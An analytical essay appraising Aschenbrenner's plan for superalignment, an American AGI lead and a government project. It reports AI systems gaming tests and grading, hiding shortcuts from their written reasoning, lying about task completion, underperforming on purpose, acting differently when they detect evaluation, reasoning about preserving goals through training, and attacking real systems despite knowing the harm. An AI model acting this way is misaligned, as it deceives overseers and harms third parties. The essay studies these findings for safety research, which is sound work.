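"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" acknowledges two ways its experiment differs from the problem of supervising superhuman models. The large models in the experiment had learned from text written by people, so they had already seen human-level performance, and superhuman skills might be harder to draw out. Future models will also be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, and might learn to do that instead of giving their own best answer. A further limit matters more to the dispute between Aschenbrenner and his critics,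 which is that the student model had no reason to hide anything. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how well a weak teacher can bring out what a strong model knows, but not whether the model would do something it knows is wrong.

A later paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), attributes the gains to the teacher and student pooling their knowledge. It studies this in 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original language tasks. A student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% when taught by a teacher with 70%, provided that the two know different things. If this explanation is right, a supervisor that closely resembles its student has less to teach it, which is awkward for a plan in which AI systems supervise models closely related to them.

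### Objections to the plan

Bensinger accepted the 2027 date as plausible but rejected the plan. He thought controllable superintelligence was "a far more speculative idea" than superintelligence itself. Labs know roughly how to make models more capable, he argued, but aligning a superintelligence would take breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe, in a field that had moved more slowly than forecasters expected. A large government bureaucracy would then have to apply those breakthroughs without a serious mistake. He compared this to opening a thirty-digit combination lock in a handful of years. He also objected that the plan includes nothing to fall back on if alignment proves too hard, which is one reason he preferred an international ban. A colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in *Situational Awareness Summarized* that his response was typical of views there.

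Mowshowitz attached tentative probabilities to his doubts. He gave about a 20% chance that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem, even a very hard one. He thought it spans several disciplines and that people have to solve it on the first try. He gave a 5% chance that side constraints would be enough for a superintelligence. He put the chance of solving the engineering parts at perhaps 40%, given several extra years and a serious effort.

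The 5% is the more damaging number because Aschenbrenner describes the whole task as adding side constraints. A model learns a constraint from cases where someone caught it breaking the rule. If it is also under strong pressure to succeed at something, training favours behaviour that gets the result without looking like a violation. That may not matter much while the raters are nearly as clever as the model, but with a superintelligence, the set of violations that nobody recognises could be enormous. Aschenbrenner would reply that good generalisation covers those cases too, so the dispute depends on how far anyone can trust that generalisation.

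Ngo, a former colleague of Aschenbrenner's, agreed that society was nowhere near ready for AGI and described how a large failure might happen. In the scenario in *Twitter thread on AI takeover scenarios* (Ngo, 2024), human-level AI is already helping people with a wide range of tasks. A lab's new model has learned the helpful persona its trainers wanted, but also a misaligned one that stays hidden until the model starts working on the lab's own research. Testing may not reveal the misaligned persona, because the tests bring out only the helpful one. The plan's second stage is to give AI systems exactly this kind of work, with access to the code and experiments that will produce the next model.

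Aschenbrenner and these critics agree about most of the facts of 2024, but disagree about how much they can infer about much smarter models from the good behaviour of existing ones. He warned in a footnote against extrapolating too far from that evidence, but his confidence that the first stage will work depends heavily on it.

### What the models wrote and what they did

The bet on readable reasoning has worked out better than the others. Leading models now think in English before they answer, and labs use this to catch misbehaviour. In August 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.8 to read about 1,600 records of AI agents doing research, and found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of them. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had found most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal it in their reasoning, but it said this might not be true of future models.

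A lab can easily make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which could have been mistaken for better behaviour. But the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the penalty had at least partly taught the model not to mention its shortcuts.

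Aschenbrenner had warned against training of this kind. Google, which avoids penalising written reasoning for the same reason, penalised it by mistake. Google noticed and had time to work out what had gone wrong. During an intelligence explosion, a lab might have only weeks, and it would be relying on that same written reasoning to judge whether the next model was safe.

The bet on generalisation looks weaker after the cybersecurity tests of 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks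 recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, bears more directly on Aschenbrenner's argument. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute says that no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reports that telling the model the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

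Aschenbrenner expected that a misbehaving model would know what it was doing and that trainers could use that knowledge. He seems to have been right that the model would know, but in these replays knowing did not stop it from misbehaving. The weak-to-strong experiment could not have revealed this, because it tested what models could get right and never gave them a reason to act against what they knew.

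Other results favour the optimists. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* showed that GPT-5 was deceptive less often than the older o3, though it still sometimes falsified results or underperformed on purpose. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. If misbehaviour simply grew with capability, the newer Claude models and GPT-5 should have behaved worse than their predecessors. These results suggest that labs can fix many failures once they have seen them.

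However, the newer Claude models also said more often that they were being tested. OpenAI has acknowledged that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test gets the same score as one that behaves well everywhere. Some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody can say how much, and this gets harder to determine as models get better at recognising tests.

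Ngo's scenario also requires a model that protects its goals during training. Apollo Research published a mild example in October 2026, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Because the model wrote out its reasoning, researchers could see that it occasionally considers, without prompting, how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, which is very different from having a hidden persona. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could also preserve bad goals.

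### AI systems as alignment researchers

The second stage raises a question that Aschenbrenner himself asked: why should a lab believe what its AI researchers report about alignment if it isn't sure they are aligned? He hoped that reliable measurements would settle it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the measurements may fail even if the AI researchers are not plotting anything.

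They picture a sequence of systems, each of which helps people estimate the probability that its successor is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If this safety assessment is good enough, the lab deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the next system. The hope is that each step is small enough for one generation to understand the next. Bowkis and colleagues grant that the first system is honest, and ask what could still go wrong.

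They reply that some of the most important work can't be checked against known answers. No one can safely test a superintelligence by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to measure something else, such as its answers on an honesty test, and judge how much that reveals. People often judge such questions badly. An AI system trained on human approval learns to produce research that people approve of, and its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people are worst at noticing.

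Combining the evidence is just as easy to get wrong. Suppose ten tests each have a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if the tests are independent, but still one in ten if they all share the same blind spot. Copies of one AI system share their weights and training, so they are likely to share blind spots too. They could also produce far more research than human reviewers could trace back to its common assumptions. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here a lab might discover the mistake only after it had deployed a misaligned system.

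Bowkis and colleagues point to errors that current models make. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lies about having completed the task in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors fairly easily for now, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get harder as labs give models work that is more difficult to check.

Researchers at Anthropic have begun to automate some of the work. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study, published in April, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the weak-to-strong problem. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, which scored 0.93, searched the large model's internal activity for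 a "truth direction", a technique Aschenbrenner had cited as a step towards a lie detector.

The models in the experiment were tiny by current standards, and the results did not generalize well. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code. Another improved the results on mathematics but worsened those on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full account of the study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 was apparently never tested at that scale.

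The agents also cheated by getting answers without using the teacher and by extracting some of the correct answers from the scoring system. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. The researchers caught and disqualified the offending entries, and they spent much less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's premise that judging is easier than doing, though the problem had a single objective score.

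In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, flattery and the leaking of private information. Public benchmarks already existed for all ten. The agents proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, looked at the score and started again. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score. The methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

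The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, and the human ideas closed 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because they could submit more than 150 attempts in a single run and learn from each score, while the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Anthropic also reports that on deception the best AI method beat the best human one by only 20%.

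One part of the study looks much like Aschenbrenner's second stage. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, had to correct the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger one that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%. This is probably the most encouraging result so far for the optimists. By 2026 a weaker model had nearly matched a lab's own alignment work on a stronger one, whereas in 2023 a chain of models had failed to improve predictions of people's preferences.

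It does not answer Bowkis and colleagues, however, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it does. They chose these ten failures partly because an objective benchmark, rather than fallible human judgment, decides whether a fix works. The same study appeared under a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), with a warning that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks, which a lab in a hurry would be doing. The monitor for cheating also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as most of the agents it checked, so they may well have shared blind spots.

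These results should raise Mowshowitz's 20% for systems slightly smarter than people, because ordinary engineering seems to fix known failures and AI can do much of it cheaply. Bensinger's comparison still holds for systems much smarter than people. There is now fairly direct evidence that AI systems are speeding up the work of building their successors, but the evidence that anyone could control a superintelligence comes from models that people can still understand and test.

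Timing makes this worse. Capabilities research mostly has quick, trustworthy scores, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, and alignment research often doesn't. If AI speeds up checkable work the most, as the findings of METR and of Kapoor and his colleagues suggest, it will probably speed up the building of superintelligence more than the hardest part of making it safe. Situational Awareness also warns that automated alignment research might fall behind because its metrics are less clear, or because an international race puts all the pressure on capabilities. Aschenbrenner proposed giving alignment a large share of the computing power and delaying the next training run when the evidence was ambiguous, which is why he wanted a lead over China.

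## Whether a national lead would be spent on safety

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States may have to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that its systems are safe. A country two years ahead could stop for that long and still be ahead. With a lead of two months, he writes, "we have no margin at all for safety", and the United States would almost certainly race.

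Aschenbrenner describes the decision twice. In *IV. The Project*, officials are considering a three-month delay when they learn that the weights have been stolen. In his chapter on superalignment, researchers catch an AI system misbehaving in a test and adjust their procedure until it stops. Their automated researchers tell them that the alignment metrics look good, but nobody fully trusts the metrics or can explain why the fix should keep working, and China is "right on our heels". The second version is more believable because the researchers could go ahead without choosing to be reckless, just by accepting a fix that seems to have worked.

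Aschenbrenner also wants time to build defences against new weapons, time for officials to think, and a big enough lead to get China to negotiate. If a few months could decide a war, as he believes, officials have a reason to keep the last few months of any lead in reserve. A two-year lead would therefore allow less than two years of safety work.

### The narrow window

Mowshowitz pointed out that this strategy helps only in a narrow range of cases, where the labs need extra time to align superintelligence but less than the lead provides. If they can align it without stopping, the United States doesn't need the lead for safety and has run the risks of a race for nothing. If they need more time than the lead provides, they still fail.

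The value of a longer lead depends on whether officials would use it for safety. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 30% chance that alignment takes less than 6 months of extra time, a 20% chance that it takes between 6 and 24 months, and a 50% chance that it takes longer. Extending a 6-month lead to 24 months would then add at most 20 percentage points to the chance of success. If there is only an even chance that officials would use the additional time for safety, it would add at most 10. But building the longer lead may require developing AI faster, or may provoke China into doing so. If that adds more than 10 points of risk, the country would be safer with the shorter lead.

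The trade-off would be much more favorable for someone who put 50% on the range from 6 to 24 months, and Aschenbrenner probably does put a lot of probability there. He writes that a lead of one or two years means "at least a reasonable margin to get safety right".

By Mowshowitz's own estimates, extra time could also bring a large benefit. He gave a 40% chance of solving the engineering parts of alignment with several extra years, and about 10% with little time and no solution already known. A gain of 30 points would justify considerable risk, but Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would not provide that much time, and Mowshowitz warned that he was not confident in these numbers. The people in charge would also have to know when to pause. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could tell which training run was about to produce the dangerous system, and thought a project could probably pause only once.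 If it paused too early, it would use up its lead studying a system that was not the dangerous one.

The window is narrow partly because this picture treats alignment as a problem that researchers either solve in time or don't. The danger might instead fall a little with every month of work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models it that way. In its illustrative numbers, a year of safety research cuts the danger of every later step to 36% of what it would have been, and by the same formula six months cuts it to about 60%. A short pause is then worth having even if a long one would be better. Waiting also carries risk, because a capable system remains dangerous while people study it. Gan, an economist, chose the rate of learning to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project rather than measuring it.

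The experiments on automated alignment research fit Gan's picture reasonably well for failures that researchers can already measure. Mowshowitz's all-or-nothing picture seems more accurate for the parts of alignment that nobody can check, which are where Aschenbrenner most needs the lead.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a precaution level s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is its skill level minus its precaution level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

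A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If n teams all take the same precautions, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

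se/μ = 1/n, and so s = μ/(en)

If that is greater than 1, every team takes complete precautions. Otherwise, the risk grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know more. With a maximum skill of 2 and full enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

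| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Two teams are in more danger when they know their relative skill, because they can tell when the race is close. A team without this knowledge chooses its precautions for the average case, in which cutting corners isn't worth the risk. A leader that knows its rival is close behind takes less than full precautions, setting their level at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in skill. If it took more, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake.

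More rivals usually also raise the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, only weak teams take risks with safety, so adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

The formula Δ/e, the leader's advantage divided by the enmity between teams, supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead improves safety. At full enmity, a leader half a point ahead takes half the possible precautions, and a leader a full point ahead takes all of them. Armstrong and colleagues also thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge, as The Project would do with the American labs.

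But merging the labs could also increase enmity. When no team knows its own skill or its rivals', the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. Replacing five competing companies with one American and one Chinese project would reduce the risk only if enmity rose to less than two and a half times its previous level. Google would hate to lose to OpenAI, but it would hardly consider that as bad as a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner writes that the survival of the free world is at stake in the race with China, and officials who believed him would consider losing almost as bad as a catastrophe, which means an enmity close to 1.

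The model also assumes the point in dispute, that the leader will spend its whole lead on precautions. The leader in the model does so because it values a narrow win as much as a wide one. A government that wanted a margin for military reasons, or didn't trust its estimate of the rival, would keep some of its lead.

A large lead might also make the country behind less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a repeated race in which unsafe development was faster but added to their own risk. Those who fell behind became more willing to choose unsafe development. This wouldn't matter in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where only the winner can cause a disaster. But Aschenbrenner expects that the United States may have to shut down rogue superintelligences that escape from other countries' careless projects. If he is right,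 greater recklessness in China could cancel some of the safety that America gains from its lead.

### Projects that kept going

*Against Aschenbrenner* (Gideon Futerman, writing as Deogin, 2024) argued that the campaign needed to gain a lead would prevent anyone from using it for safety. To win trillions of dollars and extraordinary powers for The Project, its supporters would have to persuade the country that national survival depends on beating China, which scholars call securitisation. To use the lead for safety, they would then have to persuade officials who had accepted that argument that losing some ground to China is acceptable. The people most likely to make that case might no longer have a say. Futerman noted that once the national security establishment took over atomic policy, it sidelined the scientists who wanted international control.

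He mentioned two precedents from the nuclear age. The United States began its atomic bomb programme because it feared Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. Robert Oppenheimer later testified that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than in the period after the surrender.

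The other case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American politicians and officials believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped persuade American intelligence that the Soviets had no more than about 25, fewer than the United States. The United States kept building anyway and had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in place by 1967.

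These cases are good evidence that a country can be well ahead without knowing it, and that a project can continue after the threat that justified it has gone. They are weaker evidence about whether a leading country would slow down for safety. The United States was still at war with Japan in 1945, and few of the people building bombs and missiles expected their own weapons to turn on them. The leaders of The Project would have that fear about AGI if they took alignment as seriously as Aschenbrenner does. Futerman allowed for this, since he expected a race unless officials came to see AGI itself as the threat.

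Stephen Clare, replying to Futerman online, objected that Futerman had treated the matter as a choice between narratives and ignored incentives. Clare argued that if a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world, officials would want to race however anyone had framed the issue. He also thought Futerman needed to show that securitising AI is more dangerous overall than seeking cooperation that might collapse. Futerman granted that his argument would not convince someone who firmly believed that cooperation is very hard, alignment is fairly easy and an American lead matters most.

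Clare is probably right that incentives matter more than language. But that doesn't make the plan to spend the lead on safety more likely to work, because the American government would also have an incentive to race. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on officials who value a lead of a few months enough to build The Project, and who will then give up six months of it because of an ambiguous test result.

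### Whether companies would do better

Aschenbrenner replies that private labs would be worse, since they could slow down only by coordinating, and at least a few people would be willing to ignore safety. A single government project under one chain of command, he argues, could decide to wait. Despite his objections, Mowshowitz wasn't convinced that such a project would go any faster than competing companies.

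Gan's model shows why restraint is hard for a company. The first lab to arrive wins a commercial prize, but a catastrophe destroys every lab's stake, so each lab considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In the main example, three competing labs get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much computing power each lab puts into capabilities research, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%. When one lab adopts the slower pace on its own, its rivals slow down only partway to that pace.

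Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project and adjusted the labs' sensitivity to competition until they raced at that speed, so the numbers illustrate how the incentives work and aren't predictions. Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States could use its lead to give safety work either more time or more computing power, but in the model time helps far more. Making every lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%. The slower pace takes 51 months longer than the race, so even a two-year lead would cover less than half the difference.

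A rule that binds every lab would also produce the slower pace, without a merger. So would full openness, since a lab that had to publish every finding at once could never get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but their teams learn only how strong their rivals are, while Gan's labs receive their rivals' methods. Aschenbrenner would reject openness in any case, because China would receive the methods too.

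The labs' behaviour has mostly supported his suspicion that they would not slow down alone. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 12 September, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

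There is no sign yet that any leading lab has slowed down, despite endorsements of a slowdown. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that their proposals depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic the following month, but that finding doesn't show what the company did after its announcement.

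Some labs did make sacrifices. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and that both companies committed to it. This access should make it easier to tell when a pause is necessary, but it doesn't commit anyone to pausing.

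Antitrust law may also discourage the labs from coordinating. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that within a week of the announcements, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. A merger under The Project would remove this obstacle, but so would a waiver or a law that set the same limit for everyone.

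The US government's own conduct is the critics' best evidence that it wouldn't spend a lead on safety. The White House titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. In September 2026, the leading companies were publicly asking for help to slow down, when it should have been easiest for a government to agree. President Trump pushed back, and Huamani and Chan reported that the White House didn't want to lose its edge over China.

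On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The commitments cover safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan expects the audits to reduce risk somewhat but not to slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

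A defender of The Project can answer that the White House in 2026 had not yet accepted how near or how dangerous superintelligence was, and that officials who had watched their own systems misbehave would decide differently. They might, but they would be deciding during an intelligence explosion, on ambiguous evidence, after years of working to stay ahead of China. It would help to settle in advance which test results would trigger a pause and how much of its lead the country would give up for one. Aschenbrenner wants developers to set some limits on training methods ahead of time, but he leaves the decision to slow down to whoever is in command when the results come in.

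## Whether a government project would keep the technology secure

A lead over China gives the US time for safety work only if China can't copy what the American labs have built. Aschenbrenner warned in *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that China would obtain key AGI breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless the labs changed their security practices. He thinks private companies could probably stop ordinary industrial spies, but that a powerful state with AGI as its first priority would get past them. He therefore writes, in the chapter on The Project, that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project".

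### What a spy would take

In 2024 Aschenbrenner was most afraid that China would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. China could then set copies to work on AI research immediately, even if it had been far behind. He wasn't much concerned about the theft of GPT-4's weights.

Algorithmic secrets need protection sooner, because the labs work them out years before they have AGI. If better algorithms add half an order of magnitude of effective computing power a year, two years of unshared progress are equivalent to ten times the computing power, and four years to a hundred times. Aschenbrenner guessed that American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. By his own figures, leaking one year of algorithmic progress would roughly cancel the effect of those controls.

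*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, cites a similar estimate. It found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The paper points out that stolen weights are useful at once, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

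Methods are also harder to guard than weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes and can stay on a few servers, behind interfaces that let people use the model without copying it. A method may be written down in code and documents and known to dozens of people, any of whom can give it away in conversation.

Aschenbrenner says that in 2024 thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. He thought Google probably had the best security of any lab, yet one of its engineers got AI code out by pasting it into Apple's Notes program, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them. Aschenbrenner says Google caught the engineer only because he made other mistakes, such as promptly starting companies in China.

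Intelligence agencies have broken into phones knowing only the number, and have hidden malicious code in software updates that large companies and the US government installed. Aschenbrenner expects China eventually to put billions of dollars and thousands of people into infiltrating the American effort. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably steal the model weights even after a private crash programme, and that getting the chance below 10% would more or less require a government project. Much of his case depends on this one person's opinion.

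### Five levels of security

Aschenbrenner wants to cut off the data centres from outside networks and guard them like the most secure military bases. That includes the centres that run finished models, since automated researchers would run there. Human researchers would work in a SCIF, a room built to keep out eavesdroppers. They would be vetted, monitored and regularly tested for integrity, and would know only what their work required. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body would keep trying to break in.

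*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for rating such measures. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each could probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have extended the levels to algorithmic secrets. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should mostly stop | Some of what it adds for algorithmic secrets |
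|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted disks, and sensitive research shared only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Networks with no outside connection, shielded rooms, rules on foreign travel |
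| 5 | Priority operations by the most capable states | Cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Google DeepMind admitted in 2024 that it was at the lowest level of a similar scale of its own. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most labs at level 2 or 3. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most leading developers might already follow the practices of the lower levels and could probably begin on level 3. These estimates are rough, but the labs appear to be at least two levels below what they would need to resist a priority operation by China.

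Reaching level 5 takes years. SecurityWeek quoted RAND's 2024 judgement that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible", and that some of the necessary measures could take five years. Sella Nevo, the study's first author, has since proposed a national effort to give both government and industry the option of level 5. In the version published by the think tank IFP, the White House would coordinate the work over two to three years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and aims for security against states by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on the facilities, hardware and staff that have to be planned years ahead.

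These dates are a problem for The Project as well as for the labs. Aschenbrenner expects it to start between late 2026 and 2028, and Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A merger wouldn't speed up the design of new chips or the construction of shielded facilities. Whoever owns the first automated AI researcher will probably have to protect it with whatever security exists by then, so preparing early matters more than a late change of ownership.

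### Better security without a merger

Critics of Aschenbrenner's plan agree with him that the labs' security is inadequate. Mowshowitz was about 95% confident that it was far below what the labs needed. In *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, Bensinger agreed that the labs had failed to make "IP security and closure a top priority".

One dissenter, Jordan, argued in a short online post that better security could make things worse. Jordan reasoned that few would pay to train a model that anyone could steal, because it would bring no profit or military advantage, but that if theft were impossible, whoever reached AGI first could dominate everyone else. Having no security is also unattractive, since terrorists could steal the model. But Jordan is right that good security makes winning the race more valuable, which gives everyone in it a reason to go faster.

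The agreement on better security does not extend to The Project. Mowshowitz was 95% confident that the government had to insist on better security, but only 85% confident that it had to help the labs achieve it, because they might manage on their own if they were motivated enough. Bensinger's more modest proposal was to restrict frontier AI to a small number of computing clusters and monitor them all under the same rules, with no exceptions for governments. He said he wanted to make it possible to shut down AGI development, not to centralise it.

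Aschenbrenner argues that labs neglect security because precautions that slow research by 10% put a lab at a disadvantage when its competitors don't take them, even though the country would much rather accept the slower pace than have its secrets stolen. This explanation supports a security requirement for all American labs at least as well as it supports merging them into a government project, since a requirement that binds every lab would remove the competitive disadvantage. He also cites private trading firms as proof that companies can keep secrets when they have to, even though an employee could give away a firm's methods in an hour's conversation.

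Aschenbrenner's model for The Project is the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which compete with each other. Both do classified work under government security rules, and their employees hold clearances and can go to prison for leaking. The government could treat several AI labs the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some measures at levels 4 and 5 might be impossible without the government's help, but they don't conclude that the labs must merge to receive it.

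Aschenbrenner could answer that labs with cleared staff, guarded data centres and NSA testers would already amount to most of The Project. This is a fair point, because he leaves its legal form open. If "the government project" means only that the state becomes heavily involved in protecting AI, security probably does require one. But it doesn't follow that there must be a single project or that the government must command it.

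### One target or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought compares a single project with separate labs more evenly than Aschenbrenner or most of his critics do. It thinks a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and better access to the government's expertise. But a single project would also give rivals a reason to attack harder and sooner, leaving less time to prepare its defences. And it would offer spies more ways in if it employed more people in more buildings than the separate labs had.

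Arithmetic favours the merger at first, because a thief needs only one success. If China had a 10% chance of stealing the weights from each of four equally advanced labs, and the chances were independent, it would succeed against at least one of them 34% of the time:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

A merged project with equally good defences would be safer unless China's extra effort more than tripled its chance of success. These numbers are illustrative. If just two labs had a system worth stealing, China's chance of stealing one would be 19%, and its extra effort would only have to double its chance of success to cancel the benefit of merging. The government could get some of that benefit without a merger by limiting how many companies may build the most dangerous systems.

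Forethought couldn't tell whether merging the labs would make theft more or less likely overall, but it considers China separately from other potential thieves. Better defences would probably keep out weaker states and criminals, who couldn't increase their efforts much. China could increase its efforts, and a single national project would give it the strongest motive to do so. A merger is therefore more likely to stop superintelligence spreading to rogue states than to protect America's lead over China, the benefit Aschenbrenner most wants. Forethought guesses, very tentatively, that a merger would do more harm than good overall, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

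The United States also could not hide a merged project. Several hundred well-known researchers would leave their jobs for a secure site next to some of the largest construction projects in the world. Rivals would know roughly what the project was for and where to find it, whether they wanted to steal from it, sabotage it or attack it.

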